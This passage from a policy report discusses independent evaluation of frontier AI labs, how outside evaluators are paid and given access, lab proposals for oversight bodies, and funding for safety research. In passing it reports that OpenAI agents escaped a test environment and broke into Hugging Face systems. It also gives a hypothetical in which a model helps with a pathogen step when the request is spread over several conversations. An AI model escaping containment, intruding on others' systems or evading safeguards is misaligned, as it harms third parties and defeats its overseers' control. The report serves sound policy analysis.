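| Consequence | None; the lab can cancel at any time | No release until the lab has answered; if it cancels, the evaluator can publish what it has found |

Both evaluators notice that the model will help with a step in making a pathogen if the user spreads the request over several conversations. Lab A's list has no test for this, so its evaluator mentions the problem in a private note. The lab releases the model on schedule, and nobody else learns of the problem.

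Lab B's evaluator drops a planned test and investigates. The lab replies that its account monitoring would catch such users, and it releases the model on schedule. A month later the evaluator publishes the finding, without the biological details, alongside the lab's reply. Other experts can now judge whether the monitoring is good enough.

Lab A's engagement is nominal, even though its evaluator had the same access and may have been just as competent. Lab B's engagement is substantive because the finding reached the decision-makers in time to change the decision, and they had to give a reason for going ahead, even if that was not what the evaluator might have wanted. Lab B's contract still has a weakness, since the lab pays the evaluator, who may hope for more work. The accreditation body reduces that risk by choosing the evaluator. Readers of the two press releases could not learn any of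 this without seeing the terms of the contracts.

### The labs' reasons for limits

Labs have legitimate reasons to restrict what outsiders see and say, but each reason bears on only some of the criteria.

Security is a reason to limit how deeply evaluators can access a model, since anyone who stole its weights could run it without the lab's safeguards. But Casper and colleagues point out that evaluators can study a model closely without taking a copy. A lab can let them run their analyses remotely on its servers or have them work at its offices, as nuclear inspectors do at plants. Remote access is hard to design because some combinations of internal data would allow someone to reconstruct the weights. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AISI have tried a system that protects both the model and the evaluator's tests, though only on small models that were not in commercial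 use.

Trade secrets mainly affect outside-the-box access and the publication of details. A lab may worry that an evaluator who also works for its competitors will pass on its training methods. Confidentiality agreements with real penalties can reduce this risk, and labs already accept a similar risk whenever an employee leaves for a competitor. Labs cannot waive some restrictions, because privacy law may protect training data and export controls may bar foreign nationals from seeing certain information.

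The danger of spreading harmful information mainly limits what evaluators can publish. They should not print instructions for making a weapon, and even the questions in a biological test may be too sensitive to release. This danger justifies omitting the method, but seldom the finding that a model can help someone make a weapon. If criminals could exploit a fault, a public warning may also need to wait until the lab has fixed it.

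Staff time affects depth of access, timing and the duty to respond. Engineers have to set up tests, answer questions and give interviews, and a long evaluation may delay a launch. No lab can do this for every outsider who asks, but that does not entitle it to pick the friendliest ones, because it could let an accreditation body choose.

None of these reasons justifies making an evaluator financially dependent on the lab, or letting the lab veto an unfavourable conclusion. Casper and colleagues suggest that companies may also be protecting themselves, since a thorough audit could expose poor performance or careless risk management and lead to lawsuits. In 2021, while lobbying on the European Union's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues cite this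 claim as an example and call it unsubstantiated.

### How confidential work can be substantive

Evaluators can keep a company's secrets and still report publicly. Brundage and colleagues propose that the company's board, and in some cases regulators, receive the full report. The public would get a summary of the audit's scope, assurance level and conclusions, along with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes over what to leave out, so the company could not remove an embarrassing passage by calling it sensitive.

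Delaying disclosure can also give companies a reason to fix problems. The US body that oversees financial auditors inspects audit firms and keeps certain defects confidential if the firm corrects them within twelve months. Raji and colleagues offer this as a model of restricted transparency. This approach would suit a security flaw that the lab can fix, but not a danger that users need to know about immediately.

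Some work, such as tests that draw on classified information about weapons, may be too sensitive for evaluators to publish any conclusion. A private warning can still persuade a lab to fix a serious fault, and a regulator who receives the full findings may be able to require the fix. By this report's definition, such work is still nominal because the public learns nothing from it. Evaluators can often avoid that outcome by publishing that they did the work, what access they had and whether the lab refused them anything. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count it against a lab if it refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do when a company withholds its records.

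## What labs have asked governments to fund

Evaluators that take no money from AI labs need another source of funding, and labs have several times suggested that governments provide it. Labs' requests for public support fall into five kinds: funding explicitly for safety research, AI research in general, government testing bodies, computing power for academics, and tools to slow AI development. Between 2023 and 2026, most requests from the leading labs were for testing bodies, and they rarely asked for funding explicitly for safety research.

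### Fifteen million dollars for NIST

In April 2023, three months before the White House commitments, Anthropic asked the congressional subcommittees that set NIST's budget to increase the agency's funding. *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* called for $15 million more than the year before and 22 more posts, which would have doubled the agency's AI staff. NIST had already requested $5 million and roughly 11 posts of that total, so Anthropic's proposal added about $10 million and 11 posts.

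Anthropic based its case for more NIST funding on the agency's budget history. Congress had last fully met NIST's AI staffing request in the 2020 budget round, which produced 12 new posts at the start of 2021. Staffing levelled off from early 2022. The budget increase NIST requested also fell, from $25 million for 2021 to $5 million for 2024, just as companies were releasing much more capable systems. While others were proposing an international AI agency or a pause in development, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark described the funding proposal to VentureBeat as "a thing we could do today that doesn't require anything too wild" (*As AI risk grows, Anthropic calls for NIST funding boost*).

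The money would have paid for NIST to catalogue existing tests of AI systems, check whether they were scientifically valid and design new ones. NIST would also have written standards for finding vulnerabilities and for disclosing information about complex systems. Anthropic wanted a voluntary test for language models, modelled on NIST's long-running comparison of companies' facial recognition software, so that developers could catch problems before release. Shared test methods fit the economic case for public money well, but Anthropic did not ask for research into making models safer, such as work on alignment or interpretability. It presented better measurement as good for innovation and public trust and, in its announcement, *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023), described it as a prerequisite for effective regulation.

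NIST gained the US AI Safety Institute later that year, but its overall budget fell by more than a tenth in fiscal year 2024, according to *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. In May 2025, Anthropic joined universities and campaign groups in a letter asking the House of Representatives to fully fund NIST's AI work. Public Knowledge published the letter as *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter House* (2025).

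### What the labs wanted in return

In 2024 the labs' main concern was whether the new institute would survive. No law required it to exist, so a later administration could close it. That October, OpenAI and Anthropic were among more than 60 companies, universities and non-profits that urged Congress to write it into law before the end of the year. OpenAI had also endorsed the CREATE AI Act, a bill for a national pool of computing power and data for academics who study AI, including safety researchers. Congress passed neither measure that year.

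In March 2025, AI companies sent the Trump administration suggestions for its AI Action Plan. Anthropic asked the administration to preserve the US AI Safety Institute and build on the institute's testing agreements with the labs. Google asked for sustained funding for basic research, and more computing power, data and models for scientists. It also wanted a federal law to override state laws on frontier AI.

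OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership between labs and the federal government, perhaps through a remodelled AI Safety Institute. Participating labs would receive liability protection, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. Taxpayers would pay for the testing, and they or the victims would bear more of the losses if a tested model still caused harm. Liability protection would also give labs less reason to pay for safety research themselves. Some protection may be justified, because a lab may hesitate to show officials a fault that could later be used against it in court. A law could address that concern by restricting how courts use what the lab discloses, while still holding the lab liable for the harm.

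Anthropic took nearly the opposite position in its *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026). It argued that Congress should not override state laws unless it passes a federal law at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Even then, it said, federal law should displace state law only on specific functions, such as testing for catastrophic risks. A lab that complied would get no immunity or presumption in its favour if sued.

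### Paying for evaluators

The framework also contains Anthropic's broadest request for public money. Within six months of the law's passage, large developers would have to engage at least one independent evaluator regularly. The evaluator would see the company's most capable models and its unredacted risk report, and could question the company. It would then publish a review, including whether it disagreed with the company's assessment. It would have to leave out confidential information but would face few other limits, and could publish complaints about how the company had treated it.

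Anthropic suggests that governments pay evaluators directly or arrange a common industry fund. It also wants money for new organisations that hope to become evaluators, and a government agency that could eventually do evaluations itself. An agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases, to stop labs from choosing the most lenient evaluator.

Anthropic does not say how much this would cost, but Brundage and colleagues' estimates of audit prices give some idea. One limited audit a year for each of the five best-known labs would cost $1.5 million to $3 million in total. Governments or an industry fund could easily afford that, and probably more thorough audits too, though finding enough skilled evaluators might be harder.

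In a separate part of the framework, Anthropic proposes investment in measures to help society withstand biological attacks and cyberattacks, including surveillance systems, stockpiles and stronger infrastructure. It expects governments, industry and civil society to share this work. The spending would protect people from AI-assisted attacks whichever company's model the attackers used, but most of it would go to public health and security rather than AI research.

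### Three plans for an overseer

In June and July 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each published a plan for overseeing frontier AI. Axios compared the plans in *Behind the Curtain*. All three leaders want outsiders to test frontier models before release, the United States to lead, and the rules to apply only to the few models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. They disagree about who should run the system, and their plans have different implications for who pays.

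Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a federal AI regulator in an essay published on 10 June and covered in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His model is the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they can fly. Axios described an agency that could block releases from its first day. The framework that accompanied the essay is more tentative. It offers several ways to block or deter dangerous models and says lawmakers could start with a lighter system. The agency might have to go to court before blocking a model, and it might be able to act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or a finding that a model still posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Taxpayers would presumably fund the agency unless Congress let it charge fees.

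Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, followed on 14 July with *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. It is funded by the brokerage industry and supervised by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Labs would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Participation could later become a condition of selling a model. Semafor reported in *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) that the body could coordinate a slowdown if it discovered major risks.

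Under this plan the labs would pay for their own oversight. Once membership was compulsory, their contributions would work much like a levy. While it was voluntary, a lab that disliked the body's findings could stop cooperating, and the body might be reluctant to upset the members that funded it. Federal supervision would help only if the supervisor had the staff and expertise to notice such reluctance. Hassabis hoped to have the body running by the end of the year. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that, three days after he published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one developed with the Treasury secretary's involvement.

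In the *Financial Times*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a US-led international forum, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. Countries and companies that failed to comply could lose access to frontier models and markets. Axios does not mention who would pay for the forum. OpenAI has suggested such an agency since 2023, and in June 2026 it raised the possibility of a multilateral body that could "slow frontier development if necessary", according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up*.

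Altman publicly praised Hassabis's plan, and Clark called it "excellent" even though Anthropic wanted a government agency. Axios also reported the objection that all three plans could favour the companies proposing them. Large labs already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Critics call this regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading firms shape the rules to suit themselves. Anthropic's framework partly avoids the problem by exempting most small companies. It would cover only developers whose models need more than 10^25 calculations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A certification system without similar thresholds would be harder to defend against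 this criticism.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They wrote that society might need more time to deal with the risks, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

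The statement calls on the US government to "support an international effort" to create "technical and governance tools" with which the world could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not call for a slowdown yet. It specifies no sum or recipient, and "support" could equally mean diplomacy or money. Some of the tools would need research, for example into how one country could verify that another had slowed its training, but the statement does not ask for research into making AI systems themselves safe.

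Signatories had practical reasons for turning to the government. According to experts interviewed for *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the labs wanted a neutral party to check that a slowdown was happening and apply the same rules to everyone. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher who signed, said competition law can also make it risky for rival companies to agree to hold back their products. A government could give them legal protection. It could also negotiate with China, which no company can do on its country's behalf.

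*Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), shows 1,134 signatures on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic had 533 signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total soon passed 1,200. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a rough calculation, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google and DeepMind's. Mowshowitz noted that senior people were heavily represented and that xAI was conspicuously missing. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed. Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed the statement as companies.

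The wording was loose enough for people who disagreed about a slowdown to sign it, and their comments show how far apart they were:

- Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take, or whether automated AI research was the right or only thing for the government to pace. He hoped the controls would not be excessive.
- Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing AI development would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a rushed one in a crisis.
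- Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, called pacing a potentially extreme measure that the world might never need. She wanted any system to rely on measured risk and avoid arbitrary thresholds.
- Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI gave a "conflicted endorsement", because he opposed regulatory capture and worried about what governments might do with such powerful technology.
- Lauren Deason of Meta wanted much more clarity about what an ability to pace AI would mean, and supported international work to define it.
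- John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped labs would start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

Others wanted to go further. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic called for immediate binding regulation. Her colleague Grace Atwood hoped the industry would direct more of its capabilities towards safety research. Hers is one of the few comments to mention such research directly, and she was asking the companies to do it. The list is good evidence that many people inside the labs want the option to slow down, but with so many reservations, it is much weaker evidence that they would support any particular slowdown.

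Outsiders criticised the statement for being too mild. In comments that Mowshowitz quoted, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could destroy humanity, complained that phrases like "emerging risks" hid the scale of the danger. He also doubted that ordinary security measures could contain a superintelligent system. Mowshowitz agreed that the language was soft but thought it was a reasonable compromise to get so many signatures.

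In September, lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws responded much as Schulman had. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the labs to immediately establish a mutually agreed pacing framework. The labs do not need public money to start on this, but they might need legal advice on competition law, and an agreement among American companies would not bind foreign rivals.

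### The requests side by side

| Who asked | For what | Kind | Sum named | Payer and recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | More AI staff and funding at NIST (2023) | Testing body | $15 million, 22 posts | Congress to NIST |
| Anthropic, in a coalition | Full funding for NIST's AI work (2025) | Testing body | "Full" funding | Congress to NIST |
| Anthropic | Support for evaluators and a testing agency (2026) | Testing body | None | Government or an industry fund to evaluators; government to an agency |
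| Anthropic and OpenAI, in a coalition | A legal basis for the US AI Safety Institute (2024) | Testing body | None | Congress to the institute |
| OpenAI | The CREATE AI Act (2024) | Computing power for academics | None | Congress to a shared research resource |
| OpenAI | More support for the US testing centre (2026) | Testing body | None reported | Federal government to the centre |
| OpenAI | Altman's international forum (2026) | Testing body; tools to slow development | None reported | No payer reported |
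| Google | Basic research and scientists' access to computing (2025) | AI research in general; computing power for academics | None | Federal government to researchers |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis's standards body (2026) | Testing body; tools to slow development | None reported | Industry to the new body |
| Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others | *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) | Tools to slow development | None | US government; no recipient |

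None of these requests is mainly for safety research by name, although Anthropic asked in 2023 for funding to design tests for dangerous abilities, which is a form of safety research. No one in the table asked for public funding of alignment or interpretability research programmes. The one-third target for safety spending came from Bengio and colleagues, not from a lab.

The labs have some reason to prefer that governments fund testing bodies. They already employ alignment researchers, but they cannot judge their own products neutrally. Government tests can reassure customers and lawmakers and put pressure on careless competitors. They may also serve the public well, since governments need to know what models can do before they can regulate them sensibly. If governments fund AI safety as the labs ask, most of the money will probably go to measuring systems.

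### The dispute over motives

In a September 2026 blog post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained why the labs want help. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). OpenAI had learned in July that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

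Critics thought the warnings also served the companies' commercial interests. Anthropic and OpenAI had both announced in early June that they had filed preliminary papers for initial public offerings (IPOs). Gary Marcus, an academic and critic of AI hype, told Daily Sabah that their talk of a slowdown looked like "pre-IPO marketing". David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulations that would sideline its competitors.

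*Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published in the Los Angeles Times, includes several of these criticisms. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, thought the companies were trying to please investors and build a "moat" against smaller rivals by presenting themselves as the safest bet. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's Liz Bourgeois said the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, and that safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves".

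Anthropic's record partly supports its reply. It asked for NIST funding three years before it filed to sell shares, and its 2026 framework would impose costs on Anthropic itself, exempt most small companies and give Anthropic no protection from lawsuits. A company interested only in keeping out competitors would probably not have written those terms. OpenAI's 2025 proposal is easier to explain by self-interest, because it offered labs legal protection in return for voluntary cooperation. OpenAI's 2026 pause was costly, but it followed a serious failure of the company's own controls, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI would behave without such a failure.

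*Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (O'Callahan, 2026) defended the employees who signed the July statement. O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed it himself, wrote that everyone he knew on the list was sincere. The 267 anonymous signatories had no publicity to gain. But the critics' main complaint is about the companies, which can benefit even if their employees are sincere.

Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of threats to humanity was again pushing aside present dangers, such as military AI that is already used to kill people. Anthropic's framework partly supports her criticism. Its duties for developers focus on biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. Cyberattacks are a present danger, but the list includes neither military use nor mass surveillance.

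Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads a safety advocacy group, feared that the companies' talk would use up political will that could have produced real restrictions. In July, however, the employees' statement had led him to raise his estimate of the chance that the world would handle AI well. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer who signed the statement, had also lost patience by September. After receiving advice from Kokotajlo, he resigned and called for a pause in development. According to the Associated Press, the companies treated his resignation as an opportunity to advertise their safety work.

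Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US testing centre, said the companies were not asking for more oversight from the government agency equipped to provide it, and were instead promising to set their own auditing terms and choose their own evaluators. He now works for Transluce, an evaluation organisation that has tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so he knows the field well but has an interest in how labs choose evaluators. The first part of his criticism is too strong, because OpenAI had asked by August for more support for the centre, and Anthropic's June framework calls for a government agency able to evaluate models itself.

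In September, Amodei offered to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic and suggested METR as one that could help check the company's safety practices. Stosz said evaluators were still unsure what embedding would mean and whether they could investigate thoroughly without losing their independence. METR may well be an excellent choice, but three months earlier Anthropic had warned that companies might pick the least demanding evaluators, and had proposed that a government agency could assign evaluators at random.

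## Who pays for safety research now

Governments and labs already pay for some safety research outside the labs. The total is hard to calculate because ministers announce funding before departments budget for it, grants take months or years to pay out, and the same money can be counted in several totals.

### Government budgets

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) funds UK AISI and allocated it £66 million for 2025/26. DSIT (2025) planned to give it £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, or £240 million in total. The department meant this to maintain the institute's current operations, but the annual amount does not rise with inflation, so it would have bought less each year while labs kept releasing more capable models.

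These are spending plans. DSIT called its figures a guide that might not match what it spent, because it wanted to be able to move money between years and take it from programmes that were underspending or disappointing.

A year later the government changed the plan. On 24 October 2026 it announced an additional £120 million for the institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Two days earlier, governments and companies had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that much of the web relies on. The chancellor, John Healey, included the money in his Budget, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The annual increase depends on how long the money has to last. Spread over the three financial years from 2027/28, it would raise the institute's annual budget from £60 million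 to £100 million.

Most of the new security money did not go to the institute. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) lists four security programmes in the October package, and the institute's £120 million is 29 percent of their total. The largest is a £165 million biosecurity initiative, which HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) also lists. It includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats. The other two are a centre for finding weaknesses in national computer systems and a cyber defence scheme. These three programmes may protect people well against AI-assisted attacks, but little of their funding is likely to pay for research into how AI models behave. The Budget also set aside £40 million for a unit that will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents.

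The extra £120 million is worth about $160 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used in February 2026, when it valued $7.5 million at £5.6 million. That alone would cover the American testing centre's $10 million a year for 16 years.

British public money also reaches AI safety through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs high-risk research. DSIT planned to raise ARIA's budget from £184 million in 2025/26 to £400 million in 2029/30. But ARIA works in many fields, and its Safeguarded AI programme gets only part of the money, so counting the whole budget would greatly overstate safety spending. Canada, the European Union and the US National Science Foundation also fund relevant research, and a worldwide total would have to include them.

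UK AISI's budget pays for its own staff, testing and grants to others. Its first grant scheme supported 20 projects on how AI failures could spread through systems such as financial markets, hospitals and energy grids, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*. A second, the Challenge Fund, offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project on topics such as misuse and cyberattacks. The UK government gave the fund £5 million in March 2025, enough for 25 projects at the maximum grant. The institute's third scheme is much larger and combines public money with contributions from the labs.

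### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million to pay for research on alignment and on keeping AI systems under human control. By February 2026 new backers had brought the total to £27 million, and the institute announced the first 60 grants in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded about three in five of those, so fewer than one applicant in thirteen received a grant. Many of the rejected proposals may have been weak, but the number of applications suggests that the supply of researchers is not the only limit on alignment research outside the labs.

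The winning projects tend to focus on theory and new ways of building AI. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is designing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Economists including Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems in check, and what difference it makes whether a system remembers or deliberately forgets. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method that should make it easier to predict which of many possible solutions a model will reach.

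OpenAI explained this pattern in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced its $7.5 million contribution. It argued that labs are best placed for work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, and that outsiders should explore ideas that do not fit any lab's plans. This division of labour is sensible but incomplete. The labs created part of their advantage by restricting access to their models, and outsiders also need to check the labs' own research on those models.

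The institute pays grant holders monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones. Projects typically last between six months and two years. So when ministers celebrated £27 million for alignment research in February, most of the money had probably not yet reached researchers. Payment in arrears protects taxpayers, but it is awkward for a small non-profit with no savings to pay salaries from. In exceptional cases, the institute may make one payment in advance.

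In February the UK government also said, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, that a second round was due to open in the summer. By August the AI Security Institute was telling researchers, in *The Alignment Project*, that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

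*Who contributes.* The backers include:

- public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia;
- OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business;
- philanthropic funders and investors, such as Schmidt Sciences, Renaissance Philanthropy and Sympatico Ventures.

Google, Meta and xAI are not on the list.

OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the £27 million total and nearly half of the £12 million added after the launch. Davidson's *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (2025) put AWS's contribution at up to £5 million in cloud computing credits and Canada's at up to $1 million for Canadian research. The fund's website names its other backers but doesn't give their shares, so readers cannot work out from it how much of the total is public money.

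DSIT's budget includes three of the British backers: UK AISI, ARIA and UK Research and Innovation, the main national research funder. Adding the Alignment Project's £27 million to those three bodies' budgets would therefore count some of the same money twice.

Applicants for the grants first submitted a short proposal that described the problem in at most 500 words. The institute's researchers judged whether it was relevant, feasible, innovative and likely to be useful, and whether the team could deliver it. The planned timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the shortlist, which is very little for more than 800 proposals. Each shortlisted team then worked with an assigned expert, called a research sponsor, to improve its plan. A panel assessed the final version, and a selection board made the decision. The panel excluded the sponsors, which was a good precaution because they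 might have wanted their own teams to succeed.

OpenAI said its contribution neither created a new selection process nor influenced the existing one, and only allowed the fund to support more projects that experts had already vetted. The timing makes this credible, because applications had closed in September 2025, five months before OpenAI announced its contribution.

Under the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each funder may also score applications by its own criteria. A company can therefore fund the projects it prefers, even if it cannot stop the government from funding others. Funders other than the institute may also set their own grant terms, according to the institute's *How to apply*.

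Publication is the weakest part of the arrangement. Researchers asked before the first deadline whether funders would have to approve their papers. The AI Security Institute replied in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that any restrictions would depend on the funding source and project type, and advised applicants to check the requirements with their funder before releasing results. Companies that apply may receive venture capital in exchange for shares, which could bring further commercial limits. A standard right to publish, with exceptions for dangerous information, would protect researchers much better than case-by-case negotiation.

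The fund supports ways to reduce the risks from misaligned systems, so it probably would not pay for a study of whether a particular lab broke its safety promises. Its scope could exclude research that might embarrass contributors, even if none of them vetoed it.

The AI Security Institute lists Bengio among the outside experts who guide the fund's direction, and his non-profit received one of the grants. The advisers' stated role is to guide research priorities, and the institute said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage, so the grant does not mean he influenced the decision. The field is so small that excluding everyone with a connection to an adviser would rule out many good applicants, but the fund should still explain how it handled each connection.

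The Alignment Project gives researchers more distance from the labs than a direct grant would, because a public body runs the competition and other funders share the cost. But unlike a levy, it depends on companies choosing to contribute, so a lab that dislikes the results can decline to pay for the next round.

### What labs give researchers directly

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the most detailed comparison of labs' support for outside researchers. The institute (FLI) is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its index compares nine companies using evidence up to 3 June 2026. One of the indicators, "Supporting External Safety Research", covers mentoring, funding and access to models beyond what ordinary customers receive.

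| Company | Mentoring | Grants and credits | Deeper access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four-month funded fellowships; mentors at MATS | Usually $1,000 in credits, occasionally more | A few pre-deployment testing partners |
| OpenAI | Mentors at MATS | $7.5 million to the Alignment Project; up to $1,000 in credits | Trusted outside assessors |
| Google DeepMind | Mentors at MATS | A fund of $5–15 million a year, on a third party's evidence | Possible for the fund's grant holders |
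| Meta | None found | None found | Outside evaluators tested versions of its Muse Spark model before release |
| xAI | None found | None found | None found |
| Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | None found | None found | Downloadable models |

MATS pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors. Anthropic's fellowships cover similar topics, including interpretability and how to supervise AI systems that outperform people. Both programmes probably help the labs find employees. That is a reasonable return on their investment, but it may also draw talent away from universities and independent evaluators.

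The Google DeepMind entry should be treated with caution because FLI's source for the fund is a third-party website that lists grants, whereas OpenAI announced its contribution itself. If the listing is accurate, the fund would be one of the most generous programmes in the table even at the bottom of its range, which is $5 million a year, compared with OpenAI's single commitment of $7.5 million. The figure should not be included in any total until Google's own documents support it.

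FLI also credits OpenAI with supporting the Alignment Project but omits Anthropic, which had backed the project since its launch. "None found" is weaker evidence for xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud than for Meta and Z.ai, which answered FLI's survey for this edition. The other four did not, so FLI had less opportunity to learn about anything they had not publicised.

The credits from Anthropic and OpenAI cover access to their models through the interface for business customers. If a test costs ten cents, $1,000 buys 10,000 tests, plenty for many student projects. Research on agents that work for hours can cost much more. FLI reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found and exploited software flaws for as little as $50 per run. At that price, $1,000 would buy 20 runs, too few to learn much about a rare failure.

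Labs have offered far more to a government project. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for Britain's biosecurity initiative, according to UA.News' *UK government announces £600 million to protect against AI threats*. The government is putting in £165 million, but the two sums are not equivalent. Credits probably cost a lab less than their price to customers, and the labs may provide less than the full £200 million. The recipient also cannot use credits to hire a biologist or buy a competitor's product.

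*Money and access come from different companies.* FLI found no grant programme at any of the four companies at the bottom of the table, but all four release models that anyone can download. Researchers can study these models' internal workings and train them further without asking permission. DeepSeek has also released copies saved partway through training, which let researchers see how a model changed as it learned. For someone studying how models work, that could be more useful than $1,000 of access to a model they can only query.

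Anthropic and OpenAI give outsiders more money and mentoring but reserve deep access for a few testers. Downloadable models cannot fully replace that access, because a finding about one company's model may not hold for another's. Releasing models for download is also risky, because criminals can remove their safeguards as easily as researchers can.

### Industry funds and the OpenAI Foundation

Labs can also pool their grants, as they do through the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. A pooled fund can make researchers less dependent on any single company, but they may still hesitate to criticise the industry if the companies control who receives the money.

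The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, made a much larger promise when the company restructured in October 2025. It said it would initially focus on a $25 billion commitment to health and curing diseases and to "technical solutions to AI resilience". FLI's summary of the commitment does not include a split between the two areas. If 1 percent went to AI resilience, that would be $250 million, or 33 times OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project.

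Resilience is also a broader idea than safety research. Both better defences against cyberattacks and a study of why models deceive people could count as resilience work, but better defences would do little to make the models themselves safer. Grants for work like the deception study would be the ones to compare with the Alignment Project.

FLI reports that the foundation's shares in OpenAI were worth about $130 billion, so the pledge equals 19 percent of their value. The foundation would need to sell shares, borrow against them or receive income from them to pay the pledge. It would also have a financial reason to avoid funding research that might reduce OpenAI's value, for example by showing that the company should delay its next model. An independent committee with money already set aside could award the grants more freely.

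### The sums in proportion

OpenAI's $7.5 million contribution equals 0.006 percent of the foundation's $130 billion stake (7.5 ÷ 130,000). A share of spending is a fairer comparison, because nobody can spend a company's market value in a year. The table compares several sums, converted at OpenAI's February exchange rate, with the budget of a lab that spends $1 billion a year on research, the threshold in Anthropic's proposed federal framework.

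| Sum | In dollars | Share of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project (once) | $7.5 million | 0.75% |
| American testing centre (a year) | $10 million | 1% |
| Google DeepMind's fund, if the listing is right (a year) | $5–15 million | 0.5–1.5% |
| The Alignment Project's first round (total) | $36 million | 3.6% |
| UK AISI's planned budget before the October increase (a year) | $80 million | 8% |
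| One third of the lab's research budget (a year) | $333 million | 33% |

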